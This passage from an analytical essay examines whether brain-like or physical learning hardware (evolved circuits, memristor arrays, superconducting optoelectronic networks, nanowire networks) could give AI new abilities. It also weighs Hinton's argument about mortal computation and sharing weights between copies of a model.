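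Telling the waves apart is trivial with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. The circuit could use only a corner of 10 × 10 cells, each of which responds within a few nanoseconds. The waves last around a hundred thousand times longer, and many people thought the task couldn't be done.

A genetic algorithm on a desktop PC searched for the wiring. It started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each into the chip and played ten half-second tones. A string scored well if the average output voltage differed strongly between the two kinds of tone. The algorithm kept the best string, bred the others from high scorers with a few random changes, and repeated the process. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. After about 4,100 generations, it worked perfectly. The run took two to three weeks.

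The resulting circuit was very different from one an engineer would design. Logic gates are small amplifiers, and engineers arrange them so that they are nearly always fully on or fully off. The search didn't have this restriction, and it connected the gates in a tangle of feedback loops. Odd waveforms that appeared during the search suggest that many of the gates were working at voltages in between.

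Thompson then held cells at constant values, one after another, to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked worse when he held them constant, in one case much worse. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked over the range of about ten degrees that the laboratory had experienced during the experiment. When Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it by opening the windows on a breezy evening, the output began to flicker.

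In 1997, Thompson reported that when he loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the score of the best circuit fell by about 7%. Popular retellings often say instead that the circuit failed completely on another chip. Nominally identical wires and transistors differ slightly in their delays and capacitances, and the circuit had come to depend on the particular values in the first corner. Another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect in the new corner, and a further 100 generations restored perfect performance. The paper also describes a plan to make the circuits sturdier by testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures.

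The experiment is good evidence that a search on real hardware can find solutions that a designer's model leaves out. If Thompson had simulated the chip as ideal logic gates, he could not have found this circuit, because ideal gates don't interact through the power supply. This result supports the objection that a simulation may omit the physics that matters. It is much weaker evidence for new abilities, because any digital computer can tell two tones apart. Thompson's own claim was that the circuit probably used much less silicon than a human designer would need. The chip also didn't learn by itself, since a program on a PC chose every change.

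### Drift, uneven steps and other limits

Thompson's circuit used the quirks of its components, but most people who build learning hardware find such quirks a nuisance. The first is drift, the slow change of stored conductances, which looks manageable in the French experiments. Renaudineau and colleagues set 3,456 memristors to values between 16 and 100 microsiemens, and after 90 days 91% of them had moved by less than 3 microsiemens. One two-layer network lost three percentage points of accuracy within a month, and another lost nothing in two months. The team attributes this stability to their gentle pulses. When they wrote the same kind of network into the array in the conventional way and kept reading it, its accuracy fell by nearly three points in 25 hours.

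Uneven updates are a harder problem. In the worked example, the resistors changed by exactly −6, −3, +6 and +3 microsiemens, but real memristors can't be adjusted so precisely. Each pulse dissolves a little of a thin conductive filament, and the size of the step depends on chance and on how much filament remains. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States via Multi-tile Residual* (2025) cites earlier findings that training usually needs at least 256 distinct levels of conductance to reach competitive accuracy. Renaudineau and colleagues gave up on precise steps, ignoring small gradients and otherwise sending one standard pulse in the right direction.

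The pulses can only lower a memristor's conductance, so the chip raises a weight by lowering the conductance of the other memristor in the pair. Both conductances therefore fall over time, and after 2,000 to 3,000 pulses the memristors behave too erratically to be useful. Training took about 1,000 pulses. A stronger pulse can then reset the array, but this also erases what it has learned.

Noise gets worse as networks get deeper. If all layers learn at once, a random change in one layer alters the signals that the others learn from, so the errors compound. The French team therefore trained one layer at a time, even when using backpropagation.

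Dupuis and colleagues, from the same group of laboratories, found that a better learning rule can help considerably. Imprecise pulses can easily make a layer respond strongly everywhere, which is useless, so their rule rewards each layer for responses that vary across an image. They tested it on photographs of house numbers, in simulations that replayed the recorded behaviour of real devices. With the more erratic memristors, their rule scored 84.9% and backpropagation 31.5%. With phase-change memory, another type of device, the two scored about the same, but the new rule needed 6.4 pulses per device instead of 378.

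The local rule's advantage over backpropagation on imperfect hardware came from changing the algorithm. With exact arithmetic, backpropagation is more accurate, scoring 86.3% on CIFAR-10 against the local rule's 83.7%. The local rule therefore works well on noisy devices, but these tests give no reason to prefer it on a GPU.

Devices also differ from one another. Most of the 1,268 memristors that the French team measured lost conductance steadily under repeated pulses, but some hardly responded or even changed in the wrong direction. Training on the chip helps because the other weights can adjust to make up for a bad device. Pandey and colleagues found something similar in their simulation, where adding mismatched transistors and measurement noise lowered accuracy on digits by only about one percentage point. However, a network that has adapted to one chip's defects may not work on the next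 chip, which is part of what Hinton means by "mortal computation".

Physical networks that learn are still far smaller than large language models. The two-layer memristor network has about 4,000 weights, roughly 250 million times fewer than a language model with a trillion parameters. Physics-aware training has reached 10,000 parameters in an optical system, which is still a hundred million times fewer. Momeni and colleagues conclude that no training method for physical networks has yet matched backpropagation on large models. In the 2024 preprint, they wrote that an ideal method would need no mathematical model of the device, save time and energy during training, and tolerate noise, drift and differences between copies of the device. They thought no known method fully achieved any of these.

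The existing experiments are small partly because companies have spent far more on GPUs than on physical learning. At this size, they can't show whether these rules would work well or badly in a large network.

### Whether learning in the device gives new abilities

Some researchers expect physical learning to do more than save energy. van Gerven (2025), in *Neuromorphic Intelligence*, hopes for machines that use noise to learn and whose intelligent behaviour arises from the dynamics of the physical material itself. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, count local, real-time learning among the advantages of brain-like systems. They admit that conventional engineering could achieve the same things, and argue only that copying evolution's solutions may be quicker.

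The experiments so far show no sign of a new ability. On the bear task, software with the same network design did better than the memristors. A simulation based on recorded memristor behaviour closely followed the real learning curves, so the physical array didn't learn anything that the digital version missed. This comparison is roughly the simulation test described earlier. However, these teams were trying to match ordinary software rather than beat it, and their networks had only a few thousand weights, too few for anyone to expect a new kind of mind.

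Local learning doesn't need unusual physics either. Loihi and SpiNNaker, two brain-like systems built from digital circuits, can train on the chip, as Katti and colleagues note. A GPU can also run any of the rules described above, and researchers developed several of them on GPUs.

#### Continual learning

The more serious claim concerns continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing old skills. People do this all the time, but training a finished language model on new material tends to overwrite some of what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

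Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, argues for hardware that adapts after it is put to use. He estimates that language models already use about as little energy per token as people do, or less, and that the big remaining difference is in the resources needed for learning. A person can change a response within seconds of a single experience, while adapting a leading language model to a new purpose takes perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the operations used to train it. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need much less computation, and a model can also keep new information in the text it is working on, but neither is quite the same as learning from every experience.

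Storing weights in a physical device does not by itself prevent forgetting, since new pulses overwrite old conductances just as a program overwrites numbers in memory. Renaudineau and colleagues trained one array alternately on four classes of bears and four classes of birds, and it learned both well each time. But they erased everything between tasks, and they caution against treating the result as continual learning. Because their pulses only lower conductances, the array would also eventually run out of usable range. They suggest reading out each weight, resetting both of its memristors and writing the difference back, which requires some of the work that learning in the device was supposed to avoid.

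A better example is a system with phase-change memory that Momeni and colleagues describe. It learns new classes from a few examples by storing them in devices it hasn't used before. It avoids forgetting the old classes because it adds new storage instead of overwriting the old, which a digital computer can also do by adding entries to a list. According to the review, more work is needed before physical hardware can do the whole job more efficiently than a digital system.

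Hardware could still matter by reducing the energy needed for learning. *Energy-convergence trade off for the training of neural networks on bio-inspired hardware* (2025) is work towards implants that adapt to a patient's changing signals using very little power. In its tests with ferroelectric devices, another kind of adjustable memory, shorter pulses meant more rounds of training but much less energy overall, with no loss of accuracy on handwritten digits. If an implant has too little power to learn any other way, low-energy updates would give it an ability it otherwise wouldn't have.

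Learning in the device passes the feasibility test for the implant, but not for AI in general, because a data centre could run the same learning rule on the same signals and send back the new weights. Learning in the device is most useful where the connection is slow or unreliable, or where the patient would rather keep the data private.

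## The argument that brain-like hardware allows larger minds

Jeff Shainline's case for superconducting optoelectronic networks (SOENs) is largely about how big a single mind can get. In *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (2018), he argues that slow nerve fibres limit the size of brains, and that artificial neurons signalling with light could work together in far greater numbers. He wrote the paper at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), six years before he co-founded Great Sky.

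### From signal speed to the size of a mind

In Shainline's account of cognition, small groups of neurons each respond to some feature of the world, and thinking means combining their results into one coherent picture. The neurons do this by briefly firing in rhythm, with larger regions synchronizing at lower frequencies. He thinks theta oscillations, which repeat four to eight times a second, integrate information across the whole cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

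For this to work, a signal should be able to get from any neuron to any other in a few steps, so each neuron needs many connections. In a randomly wired network of N neurons with an average path of L steps, the average number of connections per neuron is

k = exp((ln N − 0.577)/L + 0.5)

If the average path between two neurons is to be two steps, each neuron needs about 400 connections in a network of 100,000 neurons and about 1,200 in a network of a million. An electronic logic gate can drive only about ten others directly, because every extra wire has to be charged. Digital brain-like chips avoid this limit by giving each neuron an address and sending all signals over shared lines, where they sometimes have to wait. A pulse of light can be split among thousands of destinations without charging any wires, as long as it contains enough photons.

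The signals also have to arrive in time. If a neuron is to influence another within one cycle of an oscillation with frequency f, its signal has at most 1/f seconds to get there. At speed v, it covers a distance of

d = v/f

If each unit is w wide, d/w units fit along that distance, and a network that extends in n dimensions can hold

N = (v/(w·f))ⁿ

units. Shainline calls them the neuronal pool. N counts the units that could synchronize with one another, which is more than the number that do so at any moment.

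### What the formula gives for a brain

The human cortex has an area of 0.095 square metres and about 16 billion neurons, so each neuron takes up a square 2.4 micrometres wide. Shainline uses a signal speed of 2 metres a second and a frequency of 6 Hz, and treats the cortex as a flat sheet (n = 2):

N = (2 / (2.4 × 10⁻⁶ × 6))² ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁰

This comes to 19 billion neurons, close to the real number. But Shainline calculated w from the real number, so the agreement shows only that a square with sides of v/f, or 33 centimetres, has an area of 0.11 square metres, about the same as the cortex. Across the theta band, from 4 to 8 Hz, the prediction falls from 43 billion neurons to 11 billion. Shainline also considers requiring time for a reply, which would halve the distance and reduce the prediction at 6 Hz to about 5 billion.

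The assumed signal speed matters even more. Some nerve fibres carry signals at over 100 metres a second, which would make the pool 2,500 times larger. Shainline answers that fast fibres are thick, and the cortex has no room for them among its dense connections. That is plausible, but it means that speed and space jointly limit the size of a brain.

### How a SOEN neuron works

A SOEN sends signals between neurons as light instead of along nerve fibres, and processes them with superconducting circuits. When a neuron fires, it switches on a tiny light source. Channels called waveguides carry the light across the chip to the neuron's synapses. At each synapse, a strip of superconducting wire detects a single photon and triggers a circuit of Josephson junctions, which are superconducting switches. This circuit adds current to a superconducting loop, and the synapse's weight determines how much.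 The current leaks away over time, as the charge in a biological neuron does. If the combined signal from all the synapses passes a threshold, an amplifier switches on the neuron's own light source.

Shainline's group had demonstrated the main components by 2020, but the light source was a weak point. In *Optoelectronic Intelligence*, Shainline reported that a link between a silicon light source and a detector had an efficiency of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while large systems would need about 10⁻³, or 2,000 times more. NIST's *Physics and Hardware for Intelligence* describes later light sources that are a hundred times brighter, and synapses with a programmable memory that can hold hundreds of values. When NIST last updated that page, in March 2025, learning on the chip was still a goal.

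### What the formula gives for light

Shainline compares SOENs with brains by counting synapses instead of neurons, because a neuron's size depends heavily on how many connections it has.

| | Human cortex | SOEN |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | 2 metres a second | 300 million metres a second |
| Width of the area per synapse | 0.024 micrometres | 19 micrometres |

The optical synapse is roughly 800 times wider, but its signals travel 150 million times faster. At the same frequency, the ratio between the two pools is

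(150,000,000 / 800)² ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁰

which Shainline gives as about 10¹⁰, or ten billion times as many synapses as a human brain. An earlier design paper, Shainline, Chiles and colleagues (2018), in *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V*, counted neurons and arrived at a factor of 10¹². The difference arises because the optical neurons in the design have only about 200 synapses each on average, compared with 10,000 in the brain.

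Shainline acknowledges that the calculation leaves out the space needed for liquid helium and for optical fibres between modules. He writes that even if these reduced the factor to its square root, a network could still have 10⁵ times as many synapses as a brain.

Both figures depend on the optical network oscillating as slowly as a brain. At 6 Hz, light travels 50,000 kilometres in one cycle, and a square sheet of chips with sides that long would cover the Earth's surface about five times over. Even the discounted network would need about 80 billion wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. One factory producing 10,000 wafers a day, Shainline's figure, would take about 22,000 years to make them.

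A faster network has to be smaller, because light travels less far in each cycle. At 1 MHz, it travels 300 metres. A flat sheet of that size, about as big as a large data centre, would hold roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, compared with about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ in the cortex. So the formula allows a network with ten billion times as many synapses as a brain, or one that runs over a hundred thousand times faster, but not both.

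Shainline and colleagues imagine a data centre with 100 trillion neurons on wafers stacked 100 deep. This would take 100 million wafers. At 200 million synapses per wafer, the system would have about 125 times as many synapses as the cortex. Each wafer would give off about one watt, on a pessimistic assumption about the light sources. Removing one watt at the wafers' operating temperature takes about a kilowatt, so cooling would need 100 gigawatts.

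Shainline is describing what physics permits, and he expects power, not signal speed, to limit optical networks in the near term. His estimate for a network the size of the human cortex is much more modest. It would fit 10,000 wafers in a cube two metres on a side, use 10 megawatts including cooling, and run 30,000 times faster than a brain. In Bostrom's terms, its advantage over people would be speed.

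### Whether digital machines face the same limit

The factor of ten billion comes from comparing light with nerve fibres, but the hardware argument requires a comparison with digital chips. Electrical signals in cables travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and data centres already connect many chips with optical fibre. A large GPU system therefore has nearly the same signal speed v as a SOEN, so the formula gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

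Shainline objects to digital hardware because its shared communication lines get congested. When many neurons fire at once, as he thinks cognition requires, their signals compete for these lines. Neurons therefore have to fire less often as the network grows. *Optoelectronic Intelligence* cites a study of a purely electronic design that could fit 250 million neurons on a wafer, compared with about a million in Shainline's own design. But with a thousand connections per neuron, the shared lines would limit the electronic neurons to 10 Hz.

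That is very slow for a machine, but it is faster than the theta rhythm. If the links between wafers could keep up, 40 electronic wafers would hold as many neurons as his 10,000 optical ones and still run at the speed of a brain. So the electronic design looks better for building the largest possible mind at human speed. The optical neurons are faster, since they could fire up to 20 million times a second.

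A digital computer can also simulate an oscillating network more slowly than a real one would run. It calculates one step for all the neurons and waits until every signal has been delivered before starting the next. Adding neurons makes each step take longer, but every signal still arrives in its cycle. The limit on size thus becomes a limit on speed, which is far less of an obstacle for a network that runs at human speed than for one running at millions of signals a second.

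### Whether intelligence needs a shared rhythm

Neuroscientists have recorded synchronized oscillations in many parts of the brain, but they disagree about whether the rhythms help neurons exchange information or are mostly a by-product of that exchange. Even if they help, it doesn't follow that signal speed sets the maximum size of a brain, and Shainline and colleagues call that claim a hypothesis in their design paper. The sperm whale's brain is much larger than a human's, so it must have faster fibres, slower rhythms or less integration than the formula assumes for humans. If evolution could adjust any of these, the size limit is flexible.

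People also combine information over periods much longer than a sixth of a second. Someone who works on a problem for a week depends on memory and notes, and most of the facts in the final answer were never active in the same cycle. Taking in a scene at a glance may require a rhythm across the whole cortex even if proving a theorem does not.

Current language models are the strongest evidence against the premise. They have no oscillations. For each token, signals pass through the layers in one direction, and the model combines information from earlier tokens with the new one. Shainline and colleagues point out that their measures of a good network can't be applied to feed-forward networks, in which no signal returns to an earlier layer. Two neurons in the same layer can't reach each other, so the average path is infinitely long. Yet networks with this basic structure have become very good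 at mathematics and persuasion.

Shainline replies that these models suit text because text is compact. In his 2026 article, he notes that a million tokens take up only a few megabytes, while ten minutes of video contain vastly more information, and that leading video models often process about one frame a second. He thinks AI has adapted to the available chips, so the success of current models doesn't show what brain-like ones could do. Continuous video seems a sensible place to look for an advantage from brain-like hardware. But current models' weakness at video could also come from a shortage of computing power, in which case a cheaper digital chip would help too.

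### Whether more synapses would bring new abilities

A larger pool of neurons is useful only if the extra neurons do something new. In a network with a billion times as many synapses as a brain, nearly all of them could be redundant. Shainline expects larger systems to process more information, provided that all neurons represent different aspects of the world and can share what they represent.

Shainline also wrote in *Optoelectronic Intelligence* that better hardware "will not lead to AGI [artificial general intelligence] without further theoretical insights". The missing insights include how to train such networks and make them intelligent. He thinks very large networks will have to learn without supervision, but no known learning rule of this kind has produced abilities close to those of today's leading models.

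Developers could avoid this problem by training a model in the usual way and loading its weights onto a SOEN, which the 2026 design allows. The hardware would then run a known algorithm, but the result would be an ordinary neural network that is faster and cheaper to run. To gain an ability that digital models lack, the SOEN would probably have to use its feedback loops and local learning in a way that nobody has yet worked out.

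Researchers can start looking for such a method in simulation. NIST offers free software that simulates SOENs ten thousand times faster than a device-by-device simulation does, with closely matching results.

Shainline comes closest to claiming a difference in kind in a passage he labels as speculation. He imagines a system that receives data from other solar systems, combines neural with quantum computing, and has insights "beyond what we can currently conceive". Much of that insight might come from the sensors. He also considers a network spread over the asteroid belt, where signals would take seconds or longer to travel between parts. He concludes that this would be a community of separate minds, much like people talking to each other. In Bostrom's terms, this would be a collective superintelligence, which would not need superconductors.

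### What Great Sky has built

By 2026 Great Sky had raised $14 million, according to the company announcement carried by I-Connect007, and had taped out three wafers, meaning that it had sent three finished designs to be manufactured. Its results are small-scale, and its projections are very large:

| Result or claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Classifying up to 10 million small images a second | Reported for the first wafer |
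| Classifying over a million spoken words a minute | Reported for the second wafer |
| A reprogrammable chip with 1,008 parameters | Built on the third wafer |
| Analysing video at 60 million frames a second | Claimed by the company; well above the reported test |
| About 100 million parameters in linked chips | Planned within roughly three years |
| About 40 billion parameters on one wafer, with continuous learning | Planned, no date given |
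| Language-model tokens at a 300th of the cost on leading GPUs | Projected |

All these figures come from a company selling the technology. Shainline gives the speeds of the first two wafers without saying how accurate they were. Great Sky's *Intelligence requires its own hardware* lists a projected price of $0.01 per million output tokens, compared with $3, in the same table as its video figures. The table appears under a statement that everything derives "from experimental data and published research". A reader could easily mistake the price for a measurement, but no chip with about a thousand parameters can run a large language model.

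The table also compares 60 million frames a second with 30 for "today's best AI hardware". Thirty frames a second is a normal video playback speed. A GPU running a tiny network on tiny images would process far more, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two kinds of hardware would perform on the same task.

Great Sky needs about 100,000 times as many parameters to get from 1,008 to 100 million. Shainline expects finer manufacturing to provide a factor of more than a hundred, and the remaining factor of up to a thousand would have to come from larger chips and from connecting many of them. The next target, 40 billion parameters on a wafer, is 200 times the number of synapses that his group thought in 2018 would fit. He now plans to stack more layers of circuits on each wafer, and some of the parameters may not need their own optical connection. He estimates that such a wafer would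 do 65 times as many operations a second as a human brain, though estimates of the brain's rate vary enormously.

Shainline has a good answer to the common worry about cooling. SOENs work at 4 kelvins, about a hundred times warmer than superconducting quantum computers, so they can use ordinary helium. He says refrigerators big enough for a system with 10 trillion parameters already exist, cost about $6 million and would make up around a fifth of the equipment cost, which implies a total of about $30 million. Elsewhere in the same article, however, $30 million is the projected cost of a model with one trillion parameters, so his estimates seem rough.

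The closest thing to an outside check came in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip* (2026) reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory and two fusion research centres worked with Great Sky to run its largest chip on data from a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The chip classified anomalies and forecast disruptions in recorded data arriving at a million samples a second. In a third task, it used simulated data to predict another kind of instability.

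This is real progress, because the data came from a working scientific instrument and the team included people from outside the company. But Brookhaven led the project, so it isn't an independent examiner. The team's paper is still in preparation, so outsiders can't yet compare the chip's accuracy with a digital chip's. Digital FPGAs can also run small neural networks at a million samples a second. Great Sky says a chip with a network ten times larger is due in December, while Brookhaven says early 2027.

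No independent group seems to have published a technical assessment of the work. Jones (2026), in the Semafor article *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives*, attributes the speed claims to Great Sky and calls the effort "a moonshot, but a much-needed one". Jones also reports that the company planned to begin delivering chips in 2026. Customers' measurements would be a much better test than anything available so far.

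### Networks that assemble themselves

In a related claim on the online forum LessWrong, Rager and Webster write that brain-like features "bias hardware towards intelligence at scale". Their main example is a network of nanowires. A researcher makes one by putting a drop of liquid containing extremely thin wires on an insulating surface, where the wires form a random tangle without anyone connecting them individually. A voltage can create or break a tiny metal filament where two wires cross, which changes the strength of that connection. Metal can also move across gaps within a wire, which changes the wiring.

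A nanowire network can be useful without being trained. In a method called reservoir computing, researchers feed a signal into the network, measure the output at several points, and train only a simple set of weights that turns these measurements into an answer. Nanowire networks have recognized images and spoken words this way. They don't need precise manufacturing, so they might also be cheap to make.

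Because of these features, and because large language models gained abilities as they grew, Rager and Webster argue that nanowire networks could become powerful once people learn to control how the networks change. But they give evidence only for lower energy use, higher speed and easier manufacture. They know of no algorithm that trains a network purely by changing its connections and wiring, and expect an external digital computer to do the training at first. The memory in current networks is also mostly short-term, which they think makes long-term self-improvement less likely.

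One commenter on the post had expected neuromorphic computing to mean custom chips and was surprised to see reservoir computing included. The commenter asked anyone who knew hardware how competitive these approaches really were. Another commenter went further than the post and predicted that AGI would become "vastly easier" if neuromorphic chips were widely used, but gave no reason.

The word "bias" seems too strong to me. A roundworm's nervous system also grows by itself, changes with experience and stores memories where it processes signals, but the worm has only about 300 neurons and isn't very intelligent. To show that one of these features favours intelligence, researchers would have to train networks with and without it on the same tasks and see whether the difference in performance grows with network size.

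## Whether learned knowledge can be copied between machines

The weights of a language model are numbers in a file and can outlast any particular computer, whereas whatever a roundworm's nervous system has learned is lost when the worm dies. Geoffrey Hinton thinks this difference matters a great deal, but he drew opposite conclusions from it within about six months. In late 2022 he recommended giving up copyable knowledge in exchange for very cheap hardware. By May 2023 he saw copying as a reason to expect digital machines to learn better than brains do.

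### Immortal and mortal computation

Hinton calls ordinary digital computation immortal because if one chip breaks, another can carry on with the same weights. This is possible because engineers make digital chips so precisely that the same program does the same thing on all of them. That precision requires energy and careful manufacturing. In mortal computation, an analog device needs less of both because it learns to use its own peculiarities. Hinton writes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that the learned knowledge is lost when this hardware dies.

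Suppose a task needs two weights with an effective strength of 60 each. Chip A's circuits happen to amplify the first weight by 1.2 and the second by 0.8, so training on that chip arrives at stored values of 50 and 75. Chip B has the opposite quirks:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Value stored on chip A | 50 | 75 |
| Effective strength on chip A | 50 × 1.2 = 60 | 75 × 0.8 = 60 |
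| Effective strength after copying to chip B | 50 × 0.8 = 40 | 75 × 1.2 = 90 |

An engineer who had measured both chips could correct for this by storing 75 and 50 on chip B. But mortal hardware is cheap partly because nobody makes such measurements, and there may be quirks nobody has thought to look for. Thompson's evolved circuit performed worse even when he moved it to another corner of the same chip.

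What a machine learns in its own hardware doesn't have to be lost when that hardware fails. A digital neuromorphic chip that changes its own weights still stores them as binary numbers, which an identical chip can use. Copying is difficult when the chips have analog parts that differ from one another.

### How Hinton changed his mind

Hinton presented mortal computation in a keynote at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. New Savanna (2022) quotes a press report in which he expected future computers to be "neuromorphic" and "mortal", with the software tied to messy analog hardware. The attraction was low cost, since according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Hinton’s “Mortal Computation” Cuts AI Costs*, such a computer could put GPT-3 in a toaster for a dollar and run on a few watts. At that price people could afford far larger networks, even if each one had to learn for itself. ArnoldIT's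 *Mortal Computation* (2022) quotes him as expecting the new type of computer "not for a few years".

Hinton gave his new view in a lecture at Cambridge on 25 May (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). In the abstract, reproduced in *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Kim, 2023), he still granted that analog machines could use very little power, but he now thought that large-scale digital computation was "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology. His first reason was that identical digital copies can study different data and pool what they learn. The second was that digital machines can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any learning method yet found for analog hardware.

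He seems to have kept this view. In a talk in Toronto in June 2025, he concluded that digital computation is preferable if the energy is available, according to justunsix's notes in *Frontiers of AI*.

### Sharing weight changes

Pooling works as follows. K copies of a model start with the same weights. Each copy reads different data and works out its own gradient g, the list of numbers that shows how its error depends on each weight. The copies then exchange gradients, and all of them make the same change:

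new w = old w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K

Suppose two copies of a model share a weight of 0.50. Based on its own data, one copy would raise the weight by 0.04, and the other would lower it by 0.02. Both copies apply the average of these changes and raise it by 0.01. A single machine would make the same change if it read both batches of data before adjusting the weight, but it would take about twice as long.

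Hinton called this "very democratic" in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. He said the copies would exchange on the order of a trillion bits if they had a trillion connections.

Even digital networks can combine what they learn by averaging their weights only if they start as matching copies and stay synchronized. If two networks start from different random weights, the unit that detects edges in one may detect colours in the other, and averaging their weights usually destroys what both have learned. Two brains, or two analog chips that each learned in their own way, don't have connections that match up in the way averaging requires.

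Adding more copies also brings diminishing returns. The average of K gradients has random errors √K times smaller than a single gradient's, so a hundred times as many copies make each step only ten times as accurate. Averaging also weakens what any single copy learns. If only one copy in 10,000 trains on a rare fact, averaging divides the resulting change by 10,000. Developers can compensate by taking larger steps or repeating the example, but larger steps eventually make training unstable. Hinton's claim that copies can absorb thousands of datasets accurately describes training, but the gain from the last thousand copies may be small.

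Hinton has compared AI copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an article in the Korean newspaper OhmyNews, objects that the language models people use do nearly all their learning before release, not in real time. This is a fair objection to the idea that chatbots learn from one another all day, but the pooling of knowledge that Hinton's argument depends on happens during training.

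The same author considers a case where one server's data would lower a weight and another's would raise it. Averaging resolves the conflict, as it does when a single machine is trained on conflicting examples. He also points out that digital copies don't behave exactly alike, because different hardware can round numbers differently or add them up in a different order. These differences are tiny compared with those between analog devices, and they can be corrected by giving every copy the same weights.

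### Teaching by imitation

Two machines that can't share weights can still teach each other. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, had the student learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, and not only from the correct one. The network computes them from a score z for each answer:

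q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is called the temperature. It is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose the teacher scores a photograph of a wolf as 6 for "wolf", 4 for "husky" and 0 for "van". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 4, they are 55%, 33% and 12%. The student learns from these probabilities that the animal is a wolf and that wolves look more like huskies than like vans. With N possible answers, a plain label can convey at most log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand answers. The probabilities carry more information, so the student can learn more from each photograph.

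Distillation doesn't depend on the teacher's hardware, so it suits mortal machines. An old analog chip could teach a new analog chip or a digital computer. But the student still has to be trained, and it learns only what the training examples cover. It may also copy the teacher's mistakes. Combining what many machines have learned is also harder. If 10,000 mortal machines have each learned something different, a student has to learn from all of them and then teach the combined knowledge back to them.

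### How much passes through each channel

Hinton likes to compare the two routes in bits. He puts human speech at roughly 100 bits per sentence, according to two sets of viewers' notes, Jason vs the Noise (2026) and Daniliants' *Hinton*. Neither is a transcript, but the figure is reasonable because the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries about one bit per letter, and a longish sentence has about a hundred letters.

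A trillion weights of 8 bits each come to 8 trillion bits. At 100 bits per sentence, 80 billion sentences would carry the same amount of information. Someone who spoke one sentence every five seconds without stopping would need about 12,700 years to say them all. A 400-gigabit-per-second link could send the weights in 20 seconds.

The raw number of bits greatly overstates how much useful knowledge a model contains, though. An untrained model with random weights takes up as many bits as a trained one but contains no learned knowledge. Many trained models also work nearly as well after developers round each weight from 8 bits to 4, which halves the total.

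The gradients that copies exchange during training are even less informative for their size. Suppose the copies together read 16 million tokens between exchanges. At about four letters per token, that text contains roughly 64 million bits by Shannon's estimate. The exchange of 8 trillion bits is 125,000 times larger. If the aim were only to pass on the facts, sending every copy the text would require far less data.

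Copies of a model exchange gradients so that each copy does not have to process all the text. The real advantage of weight sharing is that the copies divide the work of learning, and the number of bits they exchange is a poor measure of that advantage.

However, a sentence can be more useful than its 100 bits suggest. The speaker chooses it because the listener needs it, and the listener can combine it with what she already knows. "The bridge is closed" may change her plans for the whole day. A mathematician who hears which method solved a problem may be able to work out the rest of the solution alone.

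Mortal machines also wouldn't have to teach each other at the speed of speech. Suppose a teacher produces 10,000 tokens a second and sends the ten most likely choices for each token, with their probabilities. At about 25 bits per choice, that is 2.5 million bits a second, compared with 20 for a person speaking nonstop. So Hinton's comparison fits human teachers better than analog machines. Teaching between machines would probably be limited by how fast the student learns.

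### Whether analog machines have to be mortal

Some participants in online discussions of mortal computation doubt that learned knowledge would be confined to one chip. Designers could add connections that read out the activity between groups of layers, and a second chip could then learn to imitate the first, one group at a time. If a chip's weights can be set but not read, its owners could distil it once into a digital model and load the result onto any number of other chips. They could also reconstruct the weights by changing one input at a time and measuring how the outputs respond. These participants see copying as an engineering problem that a small research field could solve in a few years.

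Reconstructing a network with a trillion weights this way would take about 12 days at a million measurements a second, if each weight needed only one measurement. If noise meant repeating each measurement a hundred times, it would take more than three years, though the engineers could shorten this by testing many parts of the chip at once. That is acceptable for preserving a valuable model, but far too slow for pooling gradients during training.

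Hinton also makes the stronger claim that an exact copy may be impossible, because a machine that has learned to use its own errors won't work the same way on hardware with different errors. The LessWrong contributor "the gears to ascension" (2023) accepts this in *Hinton* but thinks it matters little, because an owner could make an inexact copy and then correct it by distillation. In the example above, copying the stored values to chip B gives 40 and 90 instead of 60 and 60. Those errors are smaller than a blank chip's, so the teacher would have less to correct. A commenter on the same post sees little use for mortal computers unless they cost several orders of magnitude less than silicon ones.

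SOENs may avoid the problem. Shainline writes that each weight is stored as a lasting current in a superconducting loop, with up to about 12 bits of precision, and that the state of every synapse "can be read out and transferred to other systems". If so, SOENs can learn in hardware without being mortal in Hinton's sense. But his article reports no test in which two chips gave the same answers from the same weights. Storing weights with 12-bit precision, or 4,096 possible values, helps little if the circuits around them differ by a few per cent from chip to chip.

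A chip that can copy a finished network may also be too slow to pool learning with other chips. Shainline says a weight can be programmed in a nanosecond. Setting a trillion weights one after another would then take 17 minutes, which is fine for a single copy. But training on the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, with an exchange every 16 million tokens, takes nearly a million exchanges. A million rounds of 17 minutes would take about 32 years, so the chip would have to set a great many weights at the same time.

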